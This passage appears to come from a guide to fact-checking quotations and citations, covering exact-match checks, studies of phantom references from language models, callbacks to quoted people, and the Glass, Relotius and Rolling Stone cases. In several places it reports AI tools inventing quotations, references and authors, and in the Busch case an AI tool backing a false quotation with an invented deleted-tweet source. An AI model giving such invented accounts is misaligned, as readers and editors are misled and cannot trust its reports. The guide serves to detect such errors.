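The checker finds the original recording, transcript or document, compares the quotation with it word for word, reads the surrounding passage, and confirms the speaker, date and occasion. The table shows these steps for Poilievre's false quotation and for the one that replaced it.

| Step | Printed on 14 April | Printed on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Find the original | The tool had linked to a video of a speech | An April speech |
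| Match the words | No match; he did not call the defectors turncoats in the April speech | The Times took the words from the speech |
| Read the surrounding passage | No passage exists | He goes on to attack "dirty backroom Liberal deals" |
| Confirm speaker, date and occasion | Right speaker, wrong month | Poilievre, in April |

The detail about "turncoats" comes from the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Poilievre actually said that when members of parliament switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing a power for voters, but the tool's sentence has him telling the defectors to resign that night, which makes it a poor account of that remark even as a summary. *Ars Technica’s AI-Fabricated Quotes* (Tsai, 2026) preserves the sentence after that remark, which contrasts the petition with party deals, in a link to the corrected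 article.

For spoken words, the best original is a recording, followed by an official transcript. Another newspaper's report is not an original. As with the coffee claim, any outlet that copied the turncoats sentence from The New York Times would only have made it look better confirmed. Automatic transcription can help locate a passage in a long recording, but it does not replace the recording. Cyca describes reporters using the software this way and then transcribing the words themselves.

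Web pages are harder to check because their authors can change them. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog wondered whether Ars Technica had quoted an earlier version of his post. It hadn't, but the question was reasonable, and a checker can prevent such doubts by saving a dated copy of the page.

With a saved copy of the original, a simple program can check the quotations without a language model. It searches the original for each quoted string, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation mark style, and lists any it can't find. Comparing the Ars Technica draft with Shambaugh's post this way would have flagged the false quotations.

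The program must require a full match. Software that compares titles often accepts near matches, which is sensible there but dangerous for quotations. Suppose a councillor in Quillhaven said "I will not vote to close the library", and the draft dropped the word "not". A common similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two strings. Here it gives 2 × 32 ÷ (36 + 32), or 94%. A program that accepted anything above 90% would pass this quotation, even though it reverses the speaker's meaning.

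Strict matching will also flag some legitimate quotations. An editor may have removed a hesitation, shortened a sentence with an ellipsis or added a name in square brackets. A translated quotation won't match at all, so someone has to compare it with the text in the original language. A person has to judge the flagged quotations, but the program keeps the list short.

If the draft names a particular speech and the checker has a complete recording, a failed search shows that the words weren't said there. If the draft says only that Poilievre "has said" something, a failed search is inconclusive, because the checker can't listen to every speech he ever gave. The editor should still cut the quotation, because the writer has to show where it came from. Asking for the date and occasion of every quotation makes it possible to disprove a false one. The false March date, for instance, gave Iris a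 manageable number of speeches to search.

A quotation's speaker also needs checking, even when the words are right. In its coverage of an AI tool in use at The Sacramento Bee, CJR describes an article that an editor changed soon after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Finding the words in the notes would not have shown which witness said them.

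As with any reworded claim, the checker has to compare a quotation with its original again after the last edit. Rosenbaum's editors may well have looked at a correct quotation in the second round and never seen that it changed in the fourth.

### True words in a false context

Exact matching shows that someone used certain words, not that the article reports his meaning fairly. Poilievre has also been a victim of this error. The columnist Maher describes a report in which CTV, a Canadian television network, spliced several clips of him into a misleading quotation. The network apologised. Each clip was genuine, so a checker who matched them one at a time would have found every word and approved the quotation.

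A program can catch some splices by requiring each quotation to appear in the source as one continuous passage. It can't judge whether words left out before or after that passage change its meaning. Poilievre introduced his real remark about petitions as "my personal opinion". An article could drop those words, quote the rest exactly, and give readers the impression that he was announcing his party's policy. Whether the omission matters depends on the article, and a checker will notice it only if he has read the start of the original sentence.

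A quotation can also mislead when the speaker was repeating an opponent's argument in order to reject it, joking, or answering a question that the article leaves out. So can an old remark presented as a reaction to this week's news. Models that summarise long documents may be especially prone to presenting a rejected view as the source's own, because reports and judgments often set out a view at length before rejecting it. To guard against these mistakes, a checker can write down the speaker's point after reading only the original, then compare it with how the draft uses the quotation.

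Rosenbaum's own article contains another kind of misplaced quotation. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its answer, attributed to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". ChatGPT no doubt produced those words, but a model's output about its developer is not a statement by the developer. A checker who wants the company's position has to find it in something the company published.

### Whether the cited work exists

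A phantom reference is a correctly formatted citation to a work that does not exist. Lawyers have filed many in court. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that, as Cyca recalls, credited real authors with books they had never written. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that a Danish board found invented sources and passages of text, made with AI, in a research article by a professor of sports history at the University of Copenhagen.

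Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models produce phantom references. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply its title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number. A program searched for each title in four indexes of published work, and the researchers reviewed every candidate match by hand. In 55.4% of the 24,518 answers, the model named a paper that the search couldn't find.

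The fabrication rate varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and the rate among the answers it gave was 21.3%. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%.

These rates are probably higher than an editor would see today. The newest model in the test came out in May 2026, and a tool that searches the web may do better than a model working from memory. The task was also unusually hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had identified as fabricated. Some of those passages may have no real paper that fits, in which case the model should decline to name one. Only two of the 26 models declined in 3% of cases or more, perhaps partly because training rewards guessing over giving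 no answer.

Across the same 50 passages, the models seldom repeated the fabrications already in print and usually invented different ones. A list of known phantom references would therefore catch few of the models' fabrications.

Even when a model names a real paper, it often gets the authors wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the others, crediting people with work they didn't do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of their answers, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. A checker who looks only at the first author and the year will miss most of these errors.

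An identifier can open a page and still belong to the wrong paper. One model in the test gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. In an earlier audit of biomedical papers, published in The Lancet in 2026, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of suspected fabrications that paired an invented title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

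The checker opens the identifier and compares the title, then the authors, journal and year, with those in the reference. If the identifier leads to a different work or to nothing, he searches for the exact title in more than one catalogue. A title that appears in none of them is probably invented, but it may belong to a book, thesis or newspaper article, which catalogues of scholarly papers cover less well. He can then try a library or the supposed publisher.

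In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), Naser tried to find ways to spot a phantom reference without a catalogue. He audited ten models by asking them for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and they produced 69,557. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, the models gave none. Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by about 19 percentage points overall. He thinks this is because recent papers appear less often in the training text, if at all.

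He proposes two rules. Under the first, a checker puts the same request to several models and keeps a reference if at least three of them give it. His search confirmed 95.6% of such references, against 16.5% of those that only one model gave. Under the second, the checker asks one model three times and keeps the references it gives at least twice. That raised the confirmed share from 28.6% to 88.9%. Both rules are based on the idea that a model invents a different paper each time but repeats a real, well-known one.

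Some of the other 83.5% were probably real works, because Naser's search demanded a close match. He classed 58.3% of the references that failed it as probably real, with slightly wrong details. With a looser threshold, the models' error rates fall from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Garbled titles probably vary between answers, as invented ones do, so the rules discard many garbled references to real papers along with the phantoms. They probably also discard obscure works that only one model cites. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are closely related. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models gave the same titles far more often than most other pairs did.

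In practice, looking up a reference takes less work than asking three models for it. In Naser's audit, the typical lookup took 1.2 seconds, so a program could search for 400 references in about eight minutes. His rules make more sense for deciding which references to look up first, or for works that no searchable catalogue covers. Even then, about one in 23 of the references that three models agreed on failed his search.

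### Whether it supports the claim

Neither test checked whether a real paper supported the sentence that cited it. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think such checks need expert review. These checks take longer than confirming that a paper exists, because somebody has to read it.

Falkenberg's work on the coffee sentence at Der Spiegel shows that a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Every reference in the chain existed, but the International Coffee Organization's figures covered only quantities and could not support a ranking by value. Similarly, if the Quillhaven draft had cited the council's finance report for its claim that the saving was 12% of the library budget, the citation would have led to a real report, but the percentage would still have been wrong.

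To check whether a cited work supports a claim, the reviewer finds the relevant passage and records the page. If he can't find one, he marks the claim as not verifiable. If he can, he compares how strongly the passage and the draft state the claim, since the draft may present an association as proof of a cause. He also checks who or what the study examined, and when. Finally, he checks whether the passage reports the study's own finding or cites another work, which he must then read too.

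An abstract is often enough to show that a citation is irrelevant, but less often enough to show that it supports a specific number. Naser's abstract, for example, gives a range of 11.4% to 56.8% for "hallucinated" references, but the finding that most of these are probably real appears only later in the paper. A model that had read only the abstract could cite the paper for the claim that up to 57% of references were invented. That claim would be false, even though the paper exists and the figure matches.

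Models have long struggled to cite sources accurately. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) cites a 2023 benchmark on which even the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. Current systems are far better, so the figure is useful mainly as a reminder that a model can retrieve a document and still cite it for something it does not contain.

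When a reference turns out not to exist, the claim has lost its support but may still be true. The reviewer should look for a source that contains the claim, and cut the claim if he can't find one. If he just substitutes a real paper on the same subject, the new reference will pass every check that it exists, even though nobody has read it. He should also check the draft's other references more closely, because the surgery paper shows how many nonexistent ones can appear together.

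### Letting software copy the record

Some of these errors arise because a model writes out names and numbers that already exist in a database. Szeider built a system that avoids this for computer science papers. The user types an informal description, such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and the model searches DBLP, a public catalogue of more than six million publications. It then passes only the chosen paper's catalogue code to a separate program. The program fetches the entry from DBLP and writes it to a file, changing only the label that the user's document needs. The authors' names, title and page numbers in that entry never pass through the model. If the code is invalid, the program returns an error and the model can try again.

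He tested the system three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using deliberately vague descriptions of 104 papers. For comparison, he also tested the same model with ordinary web search, and again when it had access to the catalogue but wrote the entries itself.

| Result | Web search | Catalogue, model writes entry | Catalogue, program copies entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
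| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Such false details disappeared when it could use the catalogue, even when it still wrote the entries itself. Having a program copy the entries prevented omissions in this test. With longer lists or weaker models, it might prevent both omissions and false details.

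The remaining error is choosing the wrong paper, which happened in about one in six cases however the entry was written. The descriptions were deliberately vague, and a user could have said which paper he meant if asked. But this error is harder to spot than a phantom reference, because the entry is complete and accurate and the link works. Only someone who knows which paper the writer wanted, or who opens the cited paper to see whether it supports the sentence, will find the mistake.

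Newsrooms could use the same design for quotations. The model would choose a passage in a stored transcript and give its position, and a program would copy the words into the article with the speaker's name and the date from the record. The paraphrase in Edwards's notes could not have entered an article this way, because its wording did not appear in Shambaugh's post. The program would still copy any mistake in the transcript, and the model could still choose a passage that leaves out an important qualification.

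The model would still write the sentences around the quotation. It could introduce Poilievre's real words about a petition with "Poilievre demanded that the defectors resign that night", and a program that checks only the text inside quotation marks would pass the paragraph.

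## Contacting the people quoted

Many quotations come from private interviews, so there may be no speech, post or transcript to compare them with. The checker can still make a callback, which means contacting someone the text quotes or describes and asking whether the quotation or description is accurate. Because the checker asks the person directly, a writer who has invented a quotation can't answer for them.

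A callback can show that a person exists, spoke to the writer and agrees with the account of what they said. But a witness who misremembered in the interview will probably make the same mistake on the phone, so a callback can't show that what they said was true.

### What the checker reads out

In Nieman Storyboard (2025), a former checker at SHAPE magazine recalls highlighting and numbering every fact and quotation. Each number referred to a document or a person she could phone. She began her calls by spelling out the person's name, even one as simple as Bob Smith.

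The New Yorker's checkers try to speak to everyone an article mentions, whether or not it quotes them. Peter Canby, then head of the department, applied this to memoirs as well, saying of the people in them, "It's their memory, too." Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017) describes how two of his checkers set out to call the 42 people in a 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team fighting to retake Mosul. Some of those people asked the checkers to call back later because they were in combat.

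The checkers don't read people their quotations because, as Canby explains in *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, people dislike how they sound and claim they meant something else. The checker gives the substance instead, and the person may correct a fact but not rewrite the interview. Borel's rule in *Fact-checking 101* is "No take backs". She suggests either paraphrasing the quotation or, in a small deception, reading it out and calling it a paraphrase.

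For technical material, Borel turns each sentence into a question, such as whether a scientist's research suggests that Asian and European genomes are about 2% Neanderthal. For sensitive material, she prefers an open request, such as "Tell me what happened the night of the accident." The answer is better evidence than a "yes" because the person has to supply the details themselves.

Paraphrasing leaves the exact words unchecked, so the checker also needs the writer's notes or recordings. The New Yorker didn't ask for these until the mid-1990s, after the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a profile by Janet Malcolm, alleging that she had compressed, rearranged and fabricated his quotations. A court cleared her of libel in 1994. Canby's checkers have since aimed both to use the notes and to call the person, because notes can be wrong or incomplete. A reporter writing by hand records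 only key phrases, and people often say the most important thing after the reporter has put the notebook away.

*The Fact Checker's Bible*, a handbook excerpted in Powell's *Is That a Fact?*, advises checkers to get the tapes even when they plan to call the people quoted, because those people may be unreachable or may deny what they said.

Publications disagree about whether to show sources the wording before publication. For *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, a 2018 survey, Borel collected the policies of science editors. Nineteen of them did not let anyone share unpublished material with sources during a fact-check. Others, including Ars Technica's, shared quotations but allowed sources to correct only factual errors. If Ars Technica had sent Scott Shambaugh the quotations attributed to him in 2026, he could have told the site before publication that they were false. Heidi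 Schultz, a checker at National Geographic, said in the survey that she wanted to send people the text because paraphrasing led to misunderstandings and hiding the wording made some people mistrustful.

### Quotations that sound right

In autumn 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, received a promising pitch from a freelancer calling herself Victoria Goldiee. It was about private "membership medicine" and already quoted several people, including the Toronto doctor Danielle Martin. His colleagues agreed to commission the article. Then the magazine contacted Martin, who said she had never heard of Goldiee.

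Hune-Brown wrote to people Goldiee had quoted elsewhere and reported their answers in The Local. A professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland hadn't spoken to Goldiee. Two designers and an architect quoted in her article for the design magazine Dwell, or their representatives, said they hadn't either. When Hune-Brown asked Goldiee about the denials by phone, she first said that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. She hung up when he brought up the Scottish professor. Dwell retracted its article, and the Scottish journal removed the one it had published.

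Hune-Brown concluded that a model had probably written much of this material, though Goldiee never admitted it. The callbacks worked without settling that question, just as they had with an earlier freelancer, Joseph Mayton. Poynter (2016) reports that The Guardian became suspicious of Mayton when people in one of his articles said they had never spoken to him. The newspaper hired fact-checkers to review his work and removed 13 items.

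The Scottish professor, Elaine Sutherland, told Hune-Brown that her false quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor said the quotations had raised no suspicion because he would have expected such remarks from those people. A checker who gives people only the substance of their quotations can therefore miss a fabrication. If the checker in Quillhaven asks Mayor Farrowby whether she found the library vote unusually hard, she may well say yes, although she never called it "the hardest vote of my career".

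The checker should therefore start by asking whether the person spoke to the writer, and when. If a model wrote the text, it is better to ask where and when the person made the remark, because it may come from a real speech or an interview with someone else. If he can't remember making it and nobody can find an original, the checker should read him the exact words. He may try to improve them, but without a recording or notes, the checker has no established wording to protect.

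Asking people directly whether they said something may not settle the question. Sally Augustin, another person quoted in the Dwell article, didn't remember speaking to Goldiee and found no trace of Goldiee in her inbox, but couldn't be sure they had never spoken. She also said that the words sounded exactly like her and that she was happy for them to stay. A checker who recorded only that she had no objection would have approved the quotation.

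Callbacks can also clear a writer of inventing an interview. A publicist confirmed that the actor Nico Santos had spoken to someone using Goldiee's name for an article in Vogue Philippines. Goldiee's essay in The Guardian about underground music in England was harder to check because it quoted nobody.

### "A Rape on Campus"

On 19 November 2014 Rolling Stone published an article in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity two years earlier. On 5 December the magazine effectively retracted her account. Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz of Columbia's journalism school investigated, using 405 pages of the reporter's notes and interviews, and published their findings in Columbia Journalism Review as *Rolling Stone’s investigation*.

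Jackie told the reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, that three friends had met her that night. In her account, two of them worried about what reporting a rape would do to their social lives. Erdely had only their first names, and asked Jackie to put her in touch with one, Ryan. Jackie later said she had run into him and he had refused to take part in "whatever little shit show you're running". Erdely stopped trying to reach him. Jackie had never asked the magazine not to contact her friends, but Erdely feared that contacting them on her own would drive Jackie away.

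The first draft gave the friends false names and quoted their conversation at length. Erdely inserted a note in bold type, "she says – all her POV", to tell her editors that the dialogue came only from Jackie. Her editor, Sean Woods, remembers asking repeatedly whether she could reach the three friends. Erdely remembers him advising her to put the matter aside for now. The magazine's records don't show who is right.

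The fact-checker noted on a draft that nobody had interviewed Ryan and that Jackie was the source for his "shit show" remark. "Put this on Jackie?" she wrote. "Any way we can confirm with him?" She pressed the point with Woods and Erdely, who decided they were comfortable not telling readers that the magazine had never contacted him. The article printed the remark as a quotation from "Randall", its pseudonym for Ryan.

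Ryan Duffin told the investigators that the conversation had never happened. He hadn't seen or communicated with Jackie since the previous April. The other two also denied saying what she had attributed to them, and all three said they would have talked to Rolling Stone. They would have told Erdely that Jackie had described her date that night as a student from her chemistry class, whereas the article described him as a lifeguard at the university pool. Erdely later said she would have switched to other cases immediately if she had known Duffin's account.

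The investigators found no evidence that Erdely had invented anything. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What was the single point of failure at Rolling Stone?* (2015), Coll pointed to the handling of the three friends. If Duffin is right, his quotation was a fabrication that reached print even though the reporter had accurately written down what she heard. The investigators could not establish what happened to Jackie that night, and they stressed that the retraction is not evidence of what happened.

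Rolling Stone's checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected details and described the scene vividly. The callback was good evidence that the article matched Jackie's account, but it could not confirm Duffin's words, which required a call to Duffin.

The magazine also contacted the fraternity but told it too little. People can contradict a detail only if the caller mentions it, but Erdely asked the fraternity's local president whether he could comment on allegations of gang rape, without giving the date or mentioning a party or a lifeguard. The checker relied on those exchanges. After publication, the fraternity said its records showed no party on that date and no member who worked as a lifeguard at the pool.

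A model could easily cause the same failure when it turns interview notes into an article, because "Jackie says Ryan said" is clumsy and a version that quotes Ryan directly reads better. The reviewer should find each quotation in the notes and check who was speaking. If one person was reporting another's words, the article has to make that clear, even if the second person later confirms them to the reviewer.

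### Who decides whether to call

Der Spiegel's rules allow a checker to contact a source who is the subject of an article only with the author's permission. Janssen adds that in practice the checkers often speak with sources. Caution is reasonable because an unexpected call can frighten a nervous source, and a company that learns the details may publish its own version first. But the rule also allows an author who has invented an interview to block the check by giving the same reasons an honest author would.

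A magazine could keep the protection without letting the author veto calls to the people quoted. The author would explain his objection to a senior editor, who would decide whether the checker may call. If the editor ruled out a call, the quotation would stay marked as unconfirmed until the checker found a recording or another witness.

Checking quotes with the speaker matters more for confidential sources than for named ones, because readers can't identify an anonymous speaker and ask whether he said it. Coronel and colleagues note that American magazine checkers sometimes speak to confidential sources. The checker then has to keep the writer's promise of secrecy.

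In Germany, sources customarily review and approve their quotations before publication. The Forward suggests that Claas Relotius could embellish his interview with Traute Lafrenz, who had resisted the Nazis, because this practice is highly unusual in American journalism. That is plausible, but approval protects against invention only if the editor receives it directly from the speaker, because a reporter who collects it can invent the approval along with the quotation.

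### Denials, silence and cost

Some people deny things they said. Canby's checkers saw this happen with powerful people in Washington and business who later regretted their remarks. A recording settles the dispute. If there are only notes, the editor has to weigh the speaker's word against the writer's.

If a living person denies a quotation in a model's output, the reviewer should look for a recording, a published original or a reporter's notes, and should cut the quotation if he finds none. The model took no part in the conversation, so its output is not evidence against the denial.

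Checkers can't treat silence as confirmation. A New Yorker checker trying to reach Dick Cheney, then vice-president, came back from lunch to a voicemail that said only "Hi, this is Dick Cheney." The Church of Scientology insisted on questions by email, so a checker sent 938. The church sent four lawyers, two publicists and 47 binders to a day-long meeting. Canby found many of the answers of little use because they were just "right" or "wrong", but the church's representatives let slip enough to lead the checkers to new sources.

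Calls also take time. In Borel's survey, Discover Magazine allowed three to four hours for all the checks on a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for those on a 3,100-word feature. The journalist Kim Cross says fact-checkers' rates often start at $50 an hour, at which 25 hours would cost $1,250. Much of the delay is waiting for people to answer, so Borel advises contacting them first and checking the easier facts in the meantime.

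### Forty quotations

How many invented quotations a checker catches by calling the people quoted depends on how many of them answer and how many of those recognise a false quotation. Suppose an article quotes 40 people once each, and four of the quotations are invented. If the checker reaches 80% of the people, and 95% of those he reaches would recognise a false quotation, his chance of catching any given invention is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. On average he catches about three of the four and misses about one. If the chances are independent, he catches all four only about a third of the time.

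These percentages are assumptions, so it is worth varying them.

| People reached | False quotations recognised | Inventions left, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 95% | 2.10 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.76 |

In the first row, most of the missed fabrications are quotations attributed to people the checker never reached, so reaching more people helps more than questioning them better. The last row is closer to the Goldiee case, in which the false quotations resembled what people really thought. A checker who gives people only the substance of their quotations might miss even more.

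The largest improvement comes from cutting every quotation whose speaker the checker couldn't reach, which lowers the first row from 0.96 to 0.16. The editor would lose eight quotations on average, about seven of them genuine, but finding recordings would save some of those seven.

If 5% of the people the checker reaches deny a genuine quotation, he will hear about 1.4 false denials alongside three true ones. An editor who treated every denial as proof of fabrication would be wrong about nearly a third of them and might accuse an honest reporter.

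The calculation assumes that false quotations are equally common among people who are easy to reach and people who are hard to reach. A human fabricator has a motive to choose someone unreachable. A model has no such motive, but it may invent the person as well as the words, in which case nobody can answer. The checker should find out why he couldn't reach someone, because a lawyer whom no directory lists is more worrying than an actor who ignores his messages.

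### Whom to call about model output

A model's draft mixes statements that somebody could confirm with others that nobody can.

| In the draft | Whom to contact | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A living person's words | That person | Recording or published original |
| A dead person's words | Nobody who can confirm them directly | Recording, letter or book |
| A document's contents | Its author, if the document is missing or unclear | The document |
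| A scene | Someone else who was there | Photograph or recording |
| The model's account of its own work | Nobody | System log, or doing the work again |

When a quotation comes from a published source, comparing the draft with the original is quicker and more exact than calling the person quoted. Calls are most useful when a model has worked from a reporter's private interviews, or when the checker has searched for the original and can't find it. The checker should look up the phone number or email address rather than take it from the model, since a model can invent contact details as easily as a quotation.

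There are more ways to check a scene than it may seem. *The Fact Checker's Bible* advises checking Joan Didion's description of a Beverly Hills party with a pink tent and two orchestras by consulting her notes or perhaps asking the hosts or another guest. In Quillhaven, the recording showed only the platform, but the councillors sitting there may have seen whether a woman in the back row wept. If one of them remembers her weeping, the article can attribute the detail to that councillor.

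Asking the model again is no substitute for contacting the person quoted, because the model is not the source of the quotation. Its second answer comes from the same training as the first, and often from the same conversation, where the first answer is now part of the text it continues. It may repeat a made-up quotation, withdraw a correct one or supply a false source. Models can sometimes recognise their own mistakes, but a model's confirmation of its own answer is not independent evidence.

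In 2025 the Swedish politician Ebba Busch apologised for reading out a false quotation attributed to the writer Elina Pahnke at the political festival in Almedalen. The quotation came from a search with an AI tool. According to Busch's statement, which the blogger Niklas reproduces, her side asked the tool for the source, and it cited a deleted tweet and gave a date. A deleted tweet would have explained why nobody could find the original. Pahnke replied that she had never written the words.

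A model's second answer can still be useful if it gives the checker something to look up, such as a page number or the time of a remark in a recording. A deleted tweet leaves almost nothing to look up, but its supposed author was alive, and Busch's staff could have asked her before the speech.

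## Testing whether sources and supporting evidence are real

Honest writers save a checker time by handing over their notes, documents and sources' phone numbers. But a writer who has invented an article can invent those too, and a checker who relies on them is only comparing two things the same person made up.

### The proof Stephen Glass supplied

The New Republic, a Washington political magazine, hired Stephen Glass in 1995. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) reports that he rose from intern to assistant editor, in practice a fact-checker, and then to associate editor. He therefore knew that the magazine's checkers mainly asked for notes. Poynter reports that if a writer's notes supported an article, the staff assumed he had done the reporting.

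Much of what we know about Glass's methods comes from the Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), which refused him a licence to practise law. In June 1996 he invented an anonymous quotation mocking a congressman as a "super hall monitor", and went on to invent whole articles. He routinely wrote elaborate false notes for the fact-checkers. Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy because his notes were so thorough. Glass tended to leave the checking until the last minute, so the checkers had to rush and couldn't do it face to face. If he couldn't support a fact, he promised to phone the source and soon came back with a confirmation and some new material, which Landau took as a sign that the checking worked.

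"Hack Heaven", in the issue of 18 May 1998, described a 15-year-old who broke into the computers of a "big-time software firm" called Jukt Micronics and then got a job there through an agent for hackers. Glass had invented the boy, the agent and the firm. When a reporter at Forbes's website raised doubts, Glass's editor, Charles Lane, went with him to the building in Bethesda, Maryland, where the hackers had supposedly held a convention. Someone who worked there said there had been no such convention.

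Glass spent that night at home making interview notes, business cards, newsletters, a voicemail box and a website. He also got his brother to pose as a source and gave his brother's mobile number as the number for Jukt Micronics, so anyone who rang to confirm the story would have reached the writer's own family. The website even carried criticisms of his article, as Robertson notes, which made the site look less like his own work.

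Jason Zengerle, who had checked "Hack Heaven", told Poynter he wished he had pressed Glass instead of taking his word. He said nobody did because the staff was so small that everyone knew each other, and challenging Glass would have meant accusing a colleague of fraud rather than pointing out a mistake. A checker can look up companies in a public register for every article without accusing anyone.

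### What Adam Penenberg checked

Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the magazine's website. He assumed at first that the article was true and that he had missed a good story. He asked hackers he trusted, and none had heard of anything in it. *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (Penenberg, 1998) describes the searches that followed, in roughly this order.

| Where he looked | What he found | What a forger would have needed |
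|---|---|---|
| Search engines | No website for the firm | A website |
| Software industry association | Nothing | A false record, or help from its staff |
| California tax board | The firm had never paid tax | Tax payments in earlier years |
| Phone listings, all 15 California area codes | No listing | An entry in the phone company's records |
| California's company register | No record of the firm | A registration dated before the article |
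| Lexis-Nexis, an archive of news articles | One mention, in Glass's article | Older articles by other journalists |
| Nevada police, radio stations and newspapers | Nobody knew of the anti-hacker radio advertisements Glass described | Many people willing to lie |
| Justice Department, FBI, customs, police in two states | Nobody had heard of two organisations he named | Officials in several agencies willing to lie |

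The web search was the weakest of these checks because Glass could make a website, and he had made one. He could also have registered a real company called Jukt Micronics, but the registration date would have exposed him, and he could not have added tax payments for past years. The other records belonged to people who had no connection to him and no reason to help.

Most of these searches found nothing, and Penenberg acknowledged how hard it is to prove that something does not exist. A real firm may trade under a name other than its legal one. If Glass had misspelt the name, every register search would have failed for the same reason, so several failed searches may amount to only one piece of evidence. The calls to Nevada avoid this problem because a radio campaign needs stations to broadcast it, and the spokesman for the state's attorney general said that he would "certainly know about it".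 Penenberg also asked the body that drafts model laws for American states about a computer security act that 21 states were supposedly considering, but it knew of no such act.

Penenberg read "Hack Heaven" on a Tuesday. Forbes presented its findings to Lane that Friday and published them that Sunday, according to *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers* (Penenberg, 1998). Several colleagues and the Forbes librarians had helped, but a magazine checker would not have needed all of these findings. Discovering that a supposedly large software firm has no registration, tax payments or phone listing is enough to stop an article. Penenberg told Robertson that his own editors would have questioned the phrase "a big-time California software firm" before making any calls, by asking what city the firm was in and whether it was public or private.

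### Whether checking can stop a deliberate deception

Penenberg exposed the article within a week by checking facts, without the notes and before anyone had confessed. Lane told Forbes that its inquiries had triggered his own. Lane concluded that "fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind." That was true of the fact-checking his magazine practised, which compared the article with material from its author.

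Lane's view fits much of Glass's other work better. Once Lane knew he was dealing with a fabricator, he spent three or four weeks going through all 42 articles Glass had written for the magazine, which also paid for a private investigator. He concluded that 27 contained fabrications. Poynter puts the total at no fewer than 36, and Glass later testified that all but a handful of the 42 contained them. Lane had never suspected four of the articles in which Glass later admitted fabrications. If the companies and laws Glass invented had been real, they should have left traces in public records, but an anonymous insult to a congressman would have left none even if someone had really said it. For remarks like that, an editor can insist that the checker speak to the anonymous source, using contact details the writer did not supply.

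Staff at Mother Jones (1998) told themselves that Glass's fabrications would never have gotten into their magazine, and picked out the sources their checkers would probably have stopped. They admitted that this was easy in hindsight. The magazine had also assigned Glass a story for the issue that carried this admission, but he never submitted it.

### Juan Moreno's trip to Arizona

Twenty years later, Claas Relotius gave Der Spiegel false evidence that was even easier to make. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) reports that he registered email addresses and Facebook accounts in the names of invented sources and shared them with editors and checkers. When he could not produce notes or recordings, he said he had forgotten or misplaced them, and the editors accepted this. Glass had needed his brother's help to answer a phone, but Relotius could answer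 emails himself, so a reply from one of those addresses would not have shown a checker that the source was real.

Moreno's suspicions began with an article he and Relotius were writing about migrants heading for the American border and the armed volunteers waiting there. The militia in the article was known to refuse journalists. One member had still let Relotius describe his violent and even criminal behaviour, but would not be photographed. Moreno first thought the man might have lied to Relotius. In mid-November 2018 he told his editors his concerns, and they dismissed them.

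While on assignment in Las Vegas, Moreno went to Arizona without telling his editors. There he met the people Relotius had supposedly interviewed, who said they had never spoken to Relotius. The editors took Moreno seriously only after that. One conversation with a person Moreno had found himself settled the matter, which no number of convincing messages from accounts Relotius had set up could have done.

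### Writers who may not exist

Glass's and Relotius's editors knew whom they employed, but many magazines commission freelancers whom nobody in the office has met, and AI models have made it much easier to pose as one. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer whose work appeared to be AI-generated. According to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Blanchard's payment details exposed the deception at Wired. The Mississippi Free Press likewise did not suspect an AI-written column until its author sent an invoice in a different name.

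An impostor can also use a real person's record. In June 2026 the magazine Science published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelancer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) reports that an impostor had sold it to the magazine using her name and published work, and had apparently relied heavily on AI to write it. The editors and interviewees had dealt with the impostor only by email. Science removed the article three months later.

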